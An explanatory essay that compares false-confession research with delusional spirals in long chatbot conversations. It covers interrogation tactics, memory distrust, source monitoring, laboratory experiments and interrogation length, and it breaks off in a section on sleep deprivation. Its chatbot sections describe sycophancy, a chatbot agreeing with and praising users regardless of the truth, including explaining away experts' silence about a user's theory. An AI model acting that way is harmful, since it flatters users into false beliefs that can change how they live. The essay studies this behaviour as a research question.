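# What false-confession research shows about how long conversations change belief

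## What false confessions are and how they are studied

A false confession is a statement in which a person accepts responsibility for a crime they did not commit. The psychologist Hugo Münsterberg devoted a chapter of *On the Witness Stand* (1908) to "untrue confessions", but systematic research began only in the 1980s. *The Science-Based Pathways to Understanding False Confessions and Wrongful Convictions* (Gudjonsson, 2021) traces this research to two murder cases of the 1970s, one American and one British, in which police had obtained confessions from innocent young people. Many false confessors know that they are innocent, but others come to believe the accusation after hours with detectives who insist on their guilt, and some of them go on to "remember" the crime.

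In recent years, some people have also come away from long conversations with AI chatbots with firmly held false beliefs. Can we learn from interrogation research how these conversations change belief? In both settings, one person spends a long time with one persistent partner and may come to accept a claim with little outside information to check it against. The settings also differ in important ways. A suspect sits in a closed room with someone who wants a confession, while a chatbot user can leave at any moment and usually meets with agreement. How far the resemblance goes depends first on the type of false confession.

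### Three types of false confession

The standard classification of false confessions as voluntary, compliant or internalized comes from the psychologists Saul Kassin and Lawrence Wrightsman (1985). *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (2025), by Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, is the fullest current review of the field and still uses this classification. Seven specialists in psychology and criminology wrote it to update *Police-induced confessions* (2010), a white paper that recommended recording all interrogations. The new version surveys the evidence and also argues for reform, making seven proposals that include limits on false evidence and on the length of questioning. Gudjonsson co-wrote it, so his own review is not an independent check on it.

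People make voluntary false confessions without any pressure from police. About 200 people volunteered confessions after the kidnapping of Charles Lindbergh's infant son in 1932. Some volunteers want notoriety or punishment, but the most common motive may be to protect someone else. In one study of young detainees, 17% said they had falsely confessed to police, and about half of those had done it to protect another person. A few volunteers sincerely believe they are guilty because they cannot tell fact from fantasy, but they already believe this before police question them.

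In a compliant false confession, a person who knows he is innocent confesses to escape pressure or to gain something, which can be as small as sleep, a phone call or permission to go home. In the Central Park jogger case of 1989, five teenagers confessed after lengthy interrogations and retracted their confessions immediately. Juries convicted them anyway, and they were exonerated in 2002. Their quick retractions give no indication that they had come to believe they were guilty.

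In an internalized false confession, an innocent person comes to believe, at least for a time, that he committed the crime. Police repeatedly questioned 14-year-old Michael Crowe about his sister's fatal stabbing and confronted him with false evidence. He concluded, "I'm not sure how I did it. All I know is I did it." Investigators later found the sister's blood on a local drifter's clothing, and prosecutors dropped the charges against Crowe. Some people who internalize guilt also confabulate, filling a gap in memory with imagined events that they mistake for real ones. In 1982, Gudjonsson and his colleague James MacKeith attributed internalized confessions to memory distrust, a doubt about one's own memory that leads a person to rely on what others say happened. In 1997, Richard Ofshe and Richard Leo proposed calling these "persuaded" false confessions because the belief is often short-lived.

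The name for internalized false confessions once included the word "coerced", which is in dispute. Welner, DeLisi and Janusewski, in *False Confessions* (2024), a review critical of much of this research, object that these suspects do not feel coerced. On their account, the suspect is in shock, or was drunk or unconscious at the time of the crime, and does not realize that the detectives suspect him. He thinks that they are there to help him and that he is helping them. This description probably understates the pressure in a case like Crowe's. But it shows how some internalized confessions are closer to a chatbot conversation than the usual picture of an interrogation suggests, because users also see the chatbot as a helper.

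Only internalized false confessions involve a change of belief. In a compliant false confession, the suspect confesses but still believes his own account of what happened. A signed statement looks the same in either case, and archival counts of false confessions include both types. A tactic that produces more false confessions may therefore not have changed anyone's beliefs, so such a finding can support a comparison with chatbots only if researchers measured belief separately.

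### How an accusatory interrogation runs

The Reid technique is the most influential interrogation method in the United States. John E. Reid developed it with Fred Inbau in the 1940s. Their manual, first published in 1962, is now in its fifth edition, and hundreds of thousands of investigators have taken the training.

The process begins with an interview meant to sort liars from truth-tellers. The investigator asks 15 to 20 set questions and watches for supposed signs of deceit, such as slouching or looking away. The research that Kassin and colleagues review gives this method little support. Laypeople judge correctly only about 54% of the time whether someone is lying, and neither training nor experience significantly improves accuracy. An innocent person can therefore be interrogated because an investigator wrongly judged them to be lying.

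That stage, the interrogation proper, has nine steps. It takes place in a small, bare, windowless room, away from the suspect's family and friends. The detective opens by asserting that the suspect committed the crime. He interrupts denials and rebuts alibis and objections. He also presents evidence, and American police may claim to have evidence that does not exist, which is called a false-evidence ploy. The Supreme Court accepted in *Frazier v. Cupp* (1969) that such deception does not by itself make a confession inadmissible.

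The detective also offers sympathy alongside the pressure. He develops a "theme", a version of events in which the crime was an accident, the victim provoked it, or circumstances were to blame. Researchers call this minimization, the use of sympathy and excuses to make confessing seem less serious. The detective then asks an "alternative question", which offers a choice between a repellent admission and a forgivable one, such as whether the suspect killed in cold blood or things went wrong by accident. Neither option lets the suspect deny the crime. When the suspect picks the milder version, the detective works to turn this first admission into a full narrative of what happened and why.

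The whole sequence serves to make denial more stressful and confession less so. Its goal is an admission that will stand up in court. Whether the suspect privately believes the admission does not matter for that goal, so any internalized belief is a by-product of methods built to obtain compliance. The makers of general-purpose chatbots do not set out to instil false beliefs either, but such beliefs can evidently form without bad intent.

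In 1992 England and Wales introduced an alternative, a national training programme called PEACE (Preparation and Planning, Engage and Explain, Account, Closure, and Evaluate), which aims to obtain reliable information. Wicklander-Zulawski, a large American training firm, stopped teaching the Reid technique in 2017, citing the risk of false confessions. Alternative methods also give experimenters something to compare accusation with.

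### Proof, counts and the missing rate

Before anyone can count false confessions, someone has to show that a confession is false. Steven Drizin and Leo, who analysed 125 American cases in 2004, named four ways:

1. No crime took place. In 1819 a Vermont court sentenced the brothers Stephen and Jesse Boorn to death for killing their sister's husband, after both had confessed. The supposed victim turned up alive in another state before Stephen's hanging.
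2. The confessor could not physically have done it, for instance because he was demonstrably somewhere else.
3. Police catch the real perpetrator, tie that person to the crime and find no connection with the confessor.
4. Forensic tests, such as DNA analysis of blood or semen, exclude the confessor.

Welner and colleagues accept nearly the same list but require the proof to be indisputable. They argue that the 2004 collection did not meet this standard because it included guilty pleas, incriminating remarks that were not confessions, and confessions that only a third party claimed to have heard.

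Even under cautious definitions, false confessions account for a substantial share of known exonerations. The National Registry of Exonerations, which records all types of American exonerations since 1989, attributes 455 of 3,608 cases (13%) to false confessions. The Innocence Project's *DNA Exonerations in the United States (1989–2020)* gives a much higher share, 29%, for the first 375 exonerations based on DNA. Part of the gap arises because the DNA figure also counts people who never confessed but were implicated by a codefendant's confession. Of the Innocence Project's 137 DNA exonerees with murder convictions, 83 (61%) had a false confession somewhere in the case, but in 20 of those only a codefendant had confessed. Without those 20, the share falls to 46%. The type of crime also matters, since the National Registry's figure is 23% for homicide cases.

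A newer list from the Wilson Center for Science and Justice at Duke University includes 455 DNA exonerations (the match with the Registry's 455 confessions is a coincidence), more than 100 of which involved false confessions. In nearly all of those confession cases, prosecutors had argued that the confession contained details only the true perpetrator could have known. Innocent people usually get such details through what researchers call contamination, in which the questioner reveals facts about the crime and the suspect repeats them as his own knowledge. A detailed and accurate confession is therefore poor evidence that the confessor believed it.

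These percentages describe convictions that were later overturned, so they don't give the rate at which innocent suspects confess. They leave out people whom police or prosecutors cleared before trial, people who pleaded guilty to a lesser charge and so closed off further scrutiny, confessions to military investigators or store security staff, and prisoners whose innocence nobody has established. The denominator is also missing, since for most of the period police neither recorded interrogations nor kept suitable statistics. In 1998 the legal scholar Paul Cassell estimated roughly one wrongful conviction from a false confession in every 30,000 convictions. Leo and Ofshe replied that no one could calculate such a figure from the data available. Neither side had data that could settle the matter, and there is no such estimate for the internalized type alone.

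### What each kind of evidence can show

Case archives show that false confessions happen when the stakes are highest, and they reveal what these cases tend to have in common. Surviving recordings can also show a suspect losing certainty. But archives contain only the false confessions that were discovered, and they lack a comparison group of innocent people who went through the same questioning without confessing. Researchers who observe live or recorded interrogations get a better picture of ordinary practice, including how often detectives use a given tactic, but they usually can't tell which suspects were innocent.

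Surveys reach far more people. Gudjonsson reports that 13.8% of 2,726 pupils questioned by police in seven European countries said they had falsely confessed, as did about 20% of Icelandic prisoners and 33.4% of Scottish prisoners. No one can verify these answers, and Welner and colleagues doubt the word of prisoners in particular. They also point out that in the Scottish study, more than 62% of those who reported a false confession had mainly wanted to cover for someone else, and only 4% had wanted to end their contact with the police. High survey rates therefore largely reflect voluntary confessions and provide little evidence about changed beliefs. A survey of 1,249 offenders with mental disorders at six American sites is a suggestive exception, because a notable share of those who reported a false confession said they had truly believed in their guilt at the time.

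Only experiments can establish cause. The researcher knows who is innocent, assigns people at random to one form of questioning or another, and compares the results. But experiments are less realistic than police interrogations. Welner and colleagues point out that of 29 experiments in a recent meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies), 23 used students, and none involved a real suspect, detective or crime. A student who signs a form does not face prison, which weakens any inference from the laboratory to murder confessions. This matters less for inferences about chatbots, because their users do not face prison either. A different concern there is that laboratory beliefs are about trivial things, while the beliefs some chatbot users acquire can change how they live.

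Kassin and colleagues sensibly base their conclusions on the agreement between these methods. When a tactic recurs in proven false confessions and also increases false confessions in randomized experiments, the two findings together are stronger evidence that it contributes to them than either is alone.

### Two laboratory procedures

Two experimental designs recur in this research. The first is the computer-crash procedure, which Kassin and Katherine Kiechel introduced in *The Social Psychology of False Confessions* (1996). Participants perform a reaction-time task on a computer, at a fast or slow pace, and are told never to press a certain key. The computer then appears to crash, and the experimenter accuses the participant of pressing it. Every participant is innocent, and at first they deny the charge. A confederate (an assistant of the experimenter posing as another participant) then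 says that she did or did not see the participant press the key. The experimenter asks for a signed confession.

The researchers separately record whether participants sign a confession, whether they come to believe they hit the key, and whether they make up details to fit that belief. The last two outcomes are the relevant ones for studying belief. However, the design makes the accusation easy to believe, because anyone typing fast might brush a wrong key without noticing. A participant who accepts the charge therefore gives up very little that he was sure of.

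Melissa Russano and colleagues devised the cheating procedure in 2005 to remove that ambiguity. A participant works on problems alongside a confederate, under rules that forbid help on some of them. In some sessions the confederate asks for forbidden help, and a participant who gives it has broken the rules. In others the confederate never asks. The experimenter then accuses every participant of cheating and seeks a signed confession, with or without promising leniency and with or without minimizing the offence. Because some participants are guilty and others innocent, researchers can see whether a tactic draws confessions mainly from the guilty. In the original study, minimization increased true confessions and increased false ones even more. But participants know whether they have just helped someone, so an innocent one who signs is almost certainly complying without believing they cheated,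 and the results apply only indirectly to chatbots.

Reports of such experiments often use two statistics, the odds ratio and Cohen's d. An odds ratio is the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another. If 20 of 100 people confess under one method and 10 of 100 under a second, the odds are 20 to 80 and 10 to 90, and the odds ratio is 2.25. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

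### How a chatbot continues a conversation

A chatbot's replies come from a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model takes in a single long text containing the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and, in some products, stored notes from past chats. It generates a word or part of a word, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete.

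The earlier messages and any stored memory make up the conversation history. The model itself does not ordinarily change during a chat, but the history grows with every turn. If a user proposes a theory in the first message and the chatbot praises it in the second, both messages are still part of the input for the fiftieth reply, and they make a similar reply more likely. In very long chats, the software may cut or summarise the oldest parts, so an early caution can be lost while recent enthusiastic messages remain.

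Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and praise its user regardless of the truth. A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user grows steadily more certain of something false. The term is not a medical diagnosis, and it applies whether the false idea came from the user or the chatbot.

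## How an innocent person comes to believe an accusation

An innocent suspect who comes to believe he is guilty starts out sure that the accusation is wrong, because he remembers the day in question. Before he can believe the accusation, he has to stop trusting that memory, or at least stop treating it as decisive. A chatbot user in a delusional spiral, by contrast, may have liked the false idea from the start.

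### From certainty to "I must have"

In *The Decision to Confess Falsely*, Ofshe and Leo (1997) argue that suspects who come to believe the accusation and suspects who confess without believing it have much the same experience until the detectives' evidence, mistaken or invented, makes their position look hopeless. Their analysis draws on more than 125 disputed interrogations that Ofshe had evaluated and on others that Leo had collected.

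A suspect who cannot explain the evidence may say he knows he is innocent because he doesn't remember committing the crime. This is a sensible defence, since most people would expect to remember killing someone, but it rests entirely on his memory, and the detective treats it as one more denial to break down. Guilty suspects often claim not to remember, so an experienced detective has an explanation ready, typically some form of amnesia. He probably doesn't believe it himself and offers it to get round what he takes to be a lie. But an innocent, confused suspect may take it seriously, especially if he has had alcoholic blackouts or a head injury, or believes that people can repress unbearable memories.

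Once a suspect accepts that he could have committed the crime and forgotten it, his lack of memory no longer suggests he is innocent. He has to work out what he did from the evidence, as a stranger would, and the evidence is false. Richard Lapointe, whom police questioned in Connecticut, signed a statement that if the evidence showed he had killed the victim, then he had killed her, though he did not remember being there. His reasoning was sound, given what he had been led to accept. Ofshe and Leo noticed that such a suspect usually concludes only that he is more likely guilty than not, and so says "I must have", "I probably did" or "I guess I did".

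Edgar Garrett went through the whole sequence in a single fourteen-hour interrogation in Goshen, Indiana, after his sixteen-year-old daughter Michelle disappeared. Detectives told him that witnesses had seen him with her, that blood, hairs and shoeprints tied him to her murder, and that he had failed a completely reliable polygraph test. He denied everything for hours. Then a detective said that he too was a drinker who had blackouts, and suggested that Garrett had had one that morning. Garrett had had blackouts in the past, but he had drunk nothing for more than a day before Michelle vanished. He began to doubt whether he had spoken to her that Sunday. Later he asked, "Well, I killed my own daughter?" and the detective said yes.

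From there Garrett supplied a story, much of it guesswork. He said he must have left her there and gone home. Between these answers he sometimes said he didn't know if he had done it. He signed four increasingly detailed statements, which followed the police theory that he had clubbed her to death. Her body turned up weeks later with thirty-four stab wounds and no significant head injury, and a jury acquitted him.

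Ofshe and Leo studied disputed cases. In a few, the suspect had been convicted, and they judged him innocent based on their own reading of the facts. Like other case archives, their collection shows how a suspect's belief can change but not how often it does.

### Peter Reilly's wording

The best-known example is Peter Reilly, who was 18 in 1973 when he found his mother beaten to death. His case became a model for internalized false confessions, and the transcript of his interrogation lets us follow how his statements changed.

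Detectives told Reilly that he had failed a polygraph test, which they presented as infallible. As Kassin and colleagues recount, he responded, "This test is giving me doubts right now." He had not yet accepted the accusation, but he had started to weigh the reported result against his own memory. Hours later he said, "Well, it really looks like I did it," as if drawing a conclusion from evidence about himself.

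Two further lines that Ofshe and Leo quote from the transcript show that Reilly believed he was guilty before he could remember the crime. He agreed with the detective and said he now believed he had done it, but added, "I don't remember doing the things that happened." Seventy transcript pages later, he was sure of his guilt because of what the detectives had shown him, but still unsure how he had done it. "It's still not all coming to me," he said. The word "still" suggests that he expected the memory to arrive, and someone who expects this is likely to mistake an image that comes to mind for the missing memory. Eventually Reilly described a vivid false memory of slashing his mother's throat with a razor. A jury convicted him, but he was soon released and exonerated.

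Gudjonsson summarises the memory researcher Daniel Schacter's explanation of why Reilly's memory did not protect him from believing the accusation. People usually say they remember something only if they can recall distinctive details, a rule of thumb that Schacter calls the distinctiveness heuristic. A killing should leave such details in memory, so their absence gives a person good reason to think he did not do it. The rule stops working if he thinks he could have forgotten even a violent crime, perhaps because he was drunk or repressed it.

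### Two accounts of the same change

Gudjonsson, Sigurdsson and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of Memory Distrust in Cases of Internalised False Confession*, put memory at the start of the process. They reviewed the literature and analysed two Icelandic cases in depth, in which five of the six people convicted showed profound distrust of their memory of the alleged offences. Gudjonsson later set out the resulting model in five stages:

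1. Trigger. An arrest, leading questions or a direct attack on his memory makes the suspect distrust it.
2. Plausibility. In a confused state, he becomes persuaded that the event could have happened. The more serious the crime, the more persuasion this takes.
3. Acceptance. He abandons his own belief in his innocence and accepts that the event may have happened.
4. Memory reconstruction. He tries to make sense of what happened, often with help from the police and visits to the crime scene.
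5. Resolution. The confusion lifts, and he typically retracts the confession.

Gudjonsson and MacKeith use the term "memory distrust syndrome" for the profound distrust that begins at the first stage. Existing memory problems or drug and alcohol misuse can make a person more vulnerable to it, and an interviewer can bring it on by undermining the person's confidence.

The first difference between the two accounts is the order of events. In Ofshe and Leo's account, interrogators attack the suspect's memory late, when the suspect has no other defence left. In the five-stage model, the suspect distrusts their memory first, which makes the accusation plausible. Reilly's case fits either order, because the polygraph result was at once evidence against him and a reason to doubt himself.

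A bigger difference between Ofshe and Leo's account and Gudjonsson's is the suspect's state of mind. Ofshe and Leo describe a psychologically normal person who reasons from false premises, while Gudjonsson gives more weight to confusion, isolation, personal vulnerability and the lack of anyone independent to turn to. On the first account, convincing false evidence and a ready explanation for the missing memory could be enough to mislead almost anyone, whereas Gudjonsson's account implies that the same evidence would affect some people far more than others. Garrett's interrogation had both elements, since the detectives invented evidence and then found a weakness, his history of blackouts, that made it believable.

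Gudjonsson also appears to disagree with Ofshe and Leo about how deeply suspects come to believe in their guilt, though less than the terms they use suggest. Ofshe and Leo hold that ordinary interrogation changes belief only temporarily and that the new belief is unstable. Gudjonsson accepts this for most cases. He thinks most such suspects never fully believed they were guilty, but accepted for a time that they may have done it or probably did. He disagrees with Ofshe and Leo about extreme treatment, such as the long solitary confinement in the Icelandic cases, which he thinks can have lasting effects on memory.

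### Pictures, guesses and memories

An innocent suspect who goes from thinking "I must have done it" to remembering a razor in their hand has mistaken something they imagined for a memory. Psychologists use the term source monitoring for judging where a memory came from, such as whether we saw something, heard about it or imagined it. We base this judgment partly on how detailed and familiar the image feels. Hours of questioning can make a crime scene feel familiar to someone who was never there.

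Tom Sawyer's interrogation in Clearwater, Florida, shows how a suspect can lose the ability to tell memory from imagination. Sawyer had been sober for thirteen months, and detectives persuaded him that a former drinker could have a "dry blackout", a memory lapse without alcohol. Then, as Ofshe and Leo document, they asked him to describe the picture in his mind. He pictured the attack in his own home, which did not fit the crime, so they pointed out that the victim's door was only a few feet away. He couldn't remember the inside of her home, so they suggested that the lights had been off. One detective argued that if Sawyer had a picture, he must have done it. Sawyer said, "See I don't know if I'm making this up or not." The detectives told him to make up a story and said they would ask at the end whether he remembered it.

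Sawyer was being asked for something close to what researchers call provoked confabulation. The neuropsychiatrist Michael Kopelman distinguishes spontaneous confabulation, which is rare and may stem from brain damage or disease, from the provoked kind, in which a person answers questions by using ordinary memory processes on a weak memory. Gudjonsson reports that provoked confabulation is more common and usually temporary. A healthy person can therefore confabulate if someone keeps pressing him for details he doesn't have.

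Stephen Miller's interviews show how a suspect can begin to doubt his own memory. Miller was one of the "Cardiff Three", who were wrongly convicted of a murder in Wales. Police recorded almost thirteen hours of his questioning on nineteen tapes, and Gudjonsson and a colleague analysed the officers' tactics and his replies. Officers challenged his version of events more than 300 times. On the seventh tape, the most coercive, he denied the accusation repeatedly and angrily. But he also began to accept that he had been "stoned" at the time of the murder, that drugs had affected his memory and that he could possibly have been at the scene. A gentler interviewer then took over from the hostile one.

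After those concessions, Miller could no longer rule out a suggested event just because he did not remember it. This interpretation of his replies, in terms of source monitoring, does not settle whether he ever privately believed he was guilty. He may have been trying to satisfy his questioners.

A person can believe an accusation without remembering the act. Michael Crowe came to believe that he had killed his sister, though he had no memory of doing so. Reilly was in the same position for much of his interrogation. Looking only for false memories would therefore miss some cases in which a long conversation has changed what someone believes.

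### Accepting a suggestion now and recalling it later

A suspect who says yes to a leading question may or may not later recall the suggested detail as part of his own memory. Researchers distinguish immediate suggestibility, accepting a suggestion during questioning, from delayed suggestibility, including suggested material in one's own later recall. Gudjonsson, Giostra and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship of compliance with immediate and delayed suggestibility*, measured both in 454 Italian schoolchildren aged 10 to 15.

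Each child heard a short story and then answered 20 questions about it, 15 of them misleading. The interviewer gave negative feedback on the answers and asked all the questions again. A week later the children recalled the story once more, and the researchers counted how many false details from the misleading questions appeared in their accounts.

In the first round, the children went along with an average of 7.5 of the 15 misleading questions. A week later, they recalled an average of only 0.7 false details from those questions. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a child may remember a false detail without mentioning it, and the children also recalled only about a quarter of the story's true details. Still, accepting misleading questions at first was only weakly correlated (0.22) with recalling false details later, and changing answers after the negative feedback had no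 significant relationship with later recall.

Compliance helps explain why children can accept a misleading question without later recalling its false details. Children who scored high on a questionnaire about going along with other people accepted many more misleading questions (a correlation of 0.50), but were only slightly more likely to recall the false details a week later (0.12). Some of them evidently agreed just to go along with the questioner. Children who rejected a misleading question and explained why it was wrong tended to recall slightly fewer false details. To explain the error, they had to keep the story separate from the suggestion.

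These children were answering questions about a story that did not concern them, so the numbers don't transfer to murder suspects or adult chatbot users. But when a suspect says "you're right" in the middle of a conversation, or a user types it, that agreement is still weak evidence of what they will believe or remember a week later.

### An experiment on memory distrust

If distrusting their own memory makes people more open to false beliefs, then lowering their trust in it should make them easier to mislead. Experiments give this mixed support. In one earlier study of five interrogation techniques, people who distrusted their memory more were also more inclined to confess falsely, but that correlation doesn't show which caused the other.

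Dudek and Polczyk (2025) ran a more direct test in *Memory distrust and imagination inflation*. Imagination inflation is a rise in people's confidence that an event happened to them after they imagine it. The study was a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected data. The analysis covered 279 adults in Poland, most of them young.

Participants first rated, on a scale from 1 to 8, how confident they were that various events had happened to them before age ten. About a week later they imagined three of six target events, while the other three served as a comparison. After another week, about half went through a procedure meant to shake their trust in their memory. This group had to recall eight childhood events, which is hard enough to make most people think their memory is poor. They also memorised words from a list of 60 and then read a false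 message saying they had done badly compared with others. Everyone then rated the childhood events again.

The procedure lowered average trust in memory from 71 to 53 on a 100-point scale, while trust barely changed in the control group. Confidence rose more for imagined events (0.74 points) than for the others (0.18), but this gap was not significantly larger among people whose trust had fallen. Dudek and Polczyk had expected a difference among participants who received cues that helped them tell imagined events from real memories, but they found none there either. An earlier Dutch experiment on the same question also found no effect.

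One secondary result may indicate a different role for distrust. In the control group, people who received two cues showed less inflation than people who received none (0.40 points against 1.15). The distrust group showed no such difference. Dudek and Polczyk suggest that distrust may have stopped the cues from working, which would fit the idea that it weakens source monitoring. However, this pattern is not reliable evidence, because the planned test for such an interaction was not significant.

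The null result has limits. Participants still rated their trust in their memory at about 53 out of 100, well short of the profound distrust Gudjonsson describes, and researchers can't ethically push people much further. The sample was big enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one. The procedure also undermined trust in memory in general without challenging participants' memories of the specific childhood events, whereas detectives challenge a suspect's memory of one particular day.

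Another difference, which seems at least as important, is that nobody in the experiment told participants the events had really happened. In both accounts of internalization, self-doubt does harm by making a person rely on someone else's version of events, which these participants didn't have. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that self-doubt alone makes imagined events more believable, but it doesn't show whether self-doubt combined with a confident claim from someone else does.

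### Which steps a chatbot user could take

The models apply most directly when a user's question concerns their own past. For example, someone might ask a chatbot whether a vague unease about childhood could be a sign of forgotten abuse. This person already has a gap in memory to explain, so nobody has to attack their memory first. Repression is a familiar explanation, although Dudek and Polczyk note that the theory has little scientific support. If the chatbot treats the idea as plausible and the user goes on to picture possible scenes, the conditions for the models' later stages are also present.

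Dudek and Polczyk describe a similar case that involved no hostile questioning. After months of therapy, Sheri Storm "remembered" childhood abuse and satanic rituals, and later realized that the abuse had never happened. Her therapist was there to help her, as users generally assume a chatbot is. Her case suggests that the process doesn't require an accusation, though a therapist has a professional authority that a chatbot may lack.

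Many of the beliefs in delusional spirals don't contradict anything the user remembers. He may become convinced that he has made a great discovery, that he has a special mission or that the chatbot is sentient. Memory distrust can't explain these beliefs, because he has no contrary memory to doubt. The obstacle is instead his own judgment. He may think, for example, that he has no training in physics, or that experts would have noticed the idea long ago if it were any good.

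A chatbot could help to remove that objection much as the amnesia story removed Reilly's. If it suggests that experts are too specialised to see the idea, their silence no longer counts against it, just as Reilly's lack of memory no longer counted in his favour. This is an inference from the interrogation cases, and the experiments on memory distrust do not test it. The suspect also loses confidence in himself and comes to depend on the detective, whereas the user with a grand theory may grow more confident in himself while losing confidence in other people and in his own earlier caution.

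Source monitoring could fail with either kind of belief. A user might offer a loose idea, get a sharper version back from the chatbot and later remember that version as his own. If the chatbot then praises it, the praise will look like independent confirmation. But unlike Garrett and Reilly during their interrogations, the user can scroll back and see who introduced each detail, unless he has deleted the conversation.

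## Length, isolation and lack of sleep

Edgar Garrett's interrogation lasted fourteen hours, and the recordings of Stephen Miller's interviews last almost thirteen. Both are typical of proven false confessions, which tend to follow far more questioning than most suspects face. But a long interrogation also isolates a suspect and often deprives him of a night's sleep. Length, isolation and lack of sleep could each wear down his resistance, but not all of them affect what he believes.

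### How long the questioning lasted

In *The Problem of False Confessions in the Post-DNA World*, Drizin and Leo could establish the length of the interrogation for 44 of their 125 proven false confessions. These interrogations lasted 16.3 hours on average, with a median of 12 hours, and one lasted at least three days.

| Length of interrogation | Share of the 44 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 hours | 16% | 7 |
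| 6–12 hours | 34% | 15 |
| 12–24 hours | 39% | 17 |
| Over 24 hours | 11% | 5 |

Ordinary interrogations are much shorter. Observational studies reviewed by Kassin and colleagues found that the vast majority in the United States and Britain last about 30 minutes to 2 hours. In a survey of 631 North American investigators, respondents said a typical interrogation lasted 1.6 hours, and their longest averaged 4.2 hours.

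Careless record-keeping cannot explain so wide a gap, but the figures are rough. Nearly two-thirds of the cases have no known duration, partly because police almost never recorded these interrogations. Drizin and Leo took some of the known times from newspaper reports they could not verify, and they warn that defence lawyers sometimes count all the time in custody as interrogation. The times also include breaks, so a sixteen-hour interrogation may include several hours in which the suspect sat alone and nobody was trying to persuade him.

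The type of crime may also explain part of the gap. Murder accounts for 81% of the 125 cases, and police probably question murder suspects for longer than others, whether they are guilty or innocent. A fairer comparison would be with murder interrogations that did not end in a false confession.

It is also unclear whether long questioning leads to confessions or suspects' resistance prolongs the questioning. Detectives usually stop soon after a suspect confesses, so the length of an interrogation partly measures how long the suspect held out. A suspect who gave in after one hour would lower the average interrogation length, even if he was the easiest to persuade. Heemskerk, Smalarz and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Self-Regulatory Decline in Accusatorial Interrogations*, describe a possible cycle in which confrontation makes suspects less cooperative and their resistance prompts the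 interrogator to press on.

Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher controls the length. In a 2013 experiment by the psychologist Stephanie Madon and colleagues, people admitted more wrongdoing as questioning went on. Longer questioning therefore probably contributes to confessions. Whether it also changes beliefs depends on how it leads people to confess.

### The wish to escape and the pull of quick relief

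The simplest explanation is that the suspect confesses to end the interrogation. Any conviction would come months later and may seem avoidable, particularly to someone who trusts that the truth will come out.

Temporal discounting is the tendency to give less weight to consequences the further off they are. In *Temporal discounting* (2012), Madon, Guyll and colleagues tested whether this tendency affects admissions. An interviewer asked students whether they had ever done each of 20 illegal or unethical things, such as shoplifting. In the version most like an interrogation, every "no" brought a long set of repetitive questions, and every "yes" made a later meeting with a police officer more likely. Students adjusted how often they admitted to things to avoid the immediate consequence, even though this increased their risk of the later one. The pattern was the same in a second experiment that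 swapped the two consequences, so the students were evidently responding to how soon a consequence would come, whichever one it was.

Tiredness seems to strengthen this preference. Scherr, Miller and Kassin (2014), in *Midnight Confessions*, used the same procedure with 60 students who were clearly either morning or evening types, and randomly assigned them to a session at 7:30 am or 7:30 pm. Students made more admissions at their worse time of day. The university's ethics board had refused to allow earlier and later sessions, so the effect appeared at fairly ordinary hours and without anyone missing a night's sleep.

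None of these studies shows a change of belief. The researchers had no way to check which admissions were true, but a student who says yes to skip 32 dull questions presumably still knows whether she has ever shoplifted. The wish to escape and the preference for quick relief can therefore explain compliant false confessions well, but internalized ones poorly. At most, they might keep a suspect from challenging a claim.

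### Weakened self-control

In 2012 the psychologist Deborah Davis and Richard Leo proposed that interrogation wears down self-regulation, the deliberate control of one's thoughts, feelings and actions in pursuit of a goal. On their account, continually resisting the urge to give in draws on a limited mental resource, which distress, fatigue and lack of sleep drain further. Once it runs low, the suspect becomes more impulsive and easier to influence.

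Heemskerk and colleagues tested part of this account in two experiments with 154 and 486 students, again using questions about past misconduct. One group had to choose between admitting something, which carried the prospect of a police meeting, and denying it, which meant answering 32 more questions. Each student in a second group got the same extra questions as a partner in the first, regardless of their own answers. A control group had neither the choice nor the extra questions. Afterwards the students worked on anagrams, not knowing that they had no solution, and the researchers measured their remaining self-control by how long they took to give up.

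In the combined data, students who had faced the choice persisted for an average of 8.5 minutes, against 10.9 minutes in the control group. Those who had only sat through the extra questions lasted 10.0 minutes, not significantly different from the control group. Persistence fell most clearly when long questioning was combined with a repeated, uncomfortable decision. This matters for chatbots because a user may spend just as many hours in conversation without facing any such decision.

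The second experiment also tested whether people who start out depleted give in more easily. Some students did the anagrams before the interview, to tire them, but they admitted no more than the others. The researchers suspect that the anagrams were too mild to have much effect. Psychologists also disagree about whether self-control runs down with use at all, an effect known as ego depletion. *Is Ego Depletion Real* (2018), a review of the dispute, found that neither side could yet make a compelling case.

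If Davis and Leo are right, weakened self-control could contribute to both kinds of false confession. Resisting an impulse to sign takes effort, and so does finding what is wrong with a detective's claim. Heemskerk and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people who had repeatedly chosen between short-term gains and long-term goals became more susceptible to suggestive questions. But we can learn little about belief from people giving up on an anagram, and going along with a suggestive question is only weak evidence of belief.

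### Being alone with the questioner

People under stress normally seek company, which eases the stress, but a suspect under interrogation cannot have it. Kassin and colleagues cite an experiment in which volunteers under physical stress had larger rises in blood pressure and the stress hormone cortisol when they were alone than when a supportive person was with them. Isolation therefore makes an interrogation harder to bear and strengthens the suspect's wish to get out, which again makes compliance more likely.

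Isolation could also affect belief more directly, because the suspect has nobody to ask whether the detectives' story makes sense. Police in Israel questioned Roman Zadorov, a Ukrainian immigrant, on and off for several days about a girl's murder. When detectives told him that the victim's blood was on his toolbox and clothing, he said it was impossible. That night he asked his cellmate whether police could make up evidence. The cellmate, an undercover detective, assured him that they wouldn't. Zadorov, confused by his own lack of memory, then confessed. A court later overturned his conviction.

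Zadorov was right to wonder whether police invent evidence, but he had no honest person to ask. A friend or lawyer could have told him that they sometimes do. Of the mechanisms discussed so far, this loss of outside correction has the clearest link to internalized confessions, and it fits Gudjonsson's emphasis on the absence of anyone independent. However, the support comes from cases, and the stress experiment did not measure belief.

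### What a night without sleep does

Long interrogations often run into the night. Danial Williams, one of four sailors in a Virginia case known as the Norfolk Four, falsely confessed to murder between 5 and 6 in the morning, after eleven hours of questioning. Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep deprivation and false confessions*, tested the effect of a night without sleep, using an adapted version of the computer-crash procedure.

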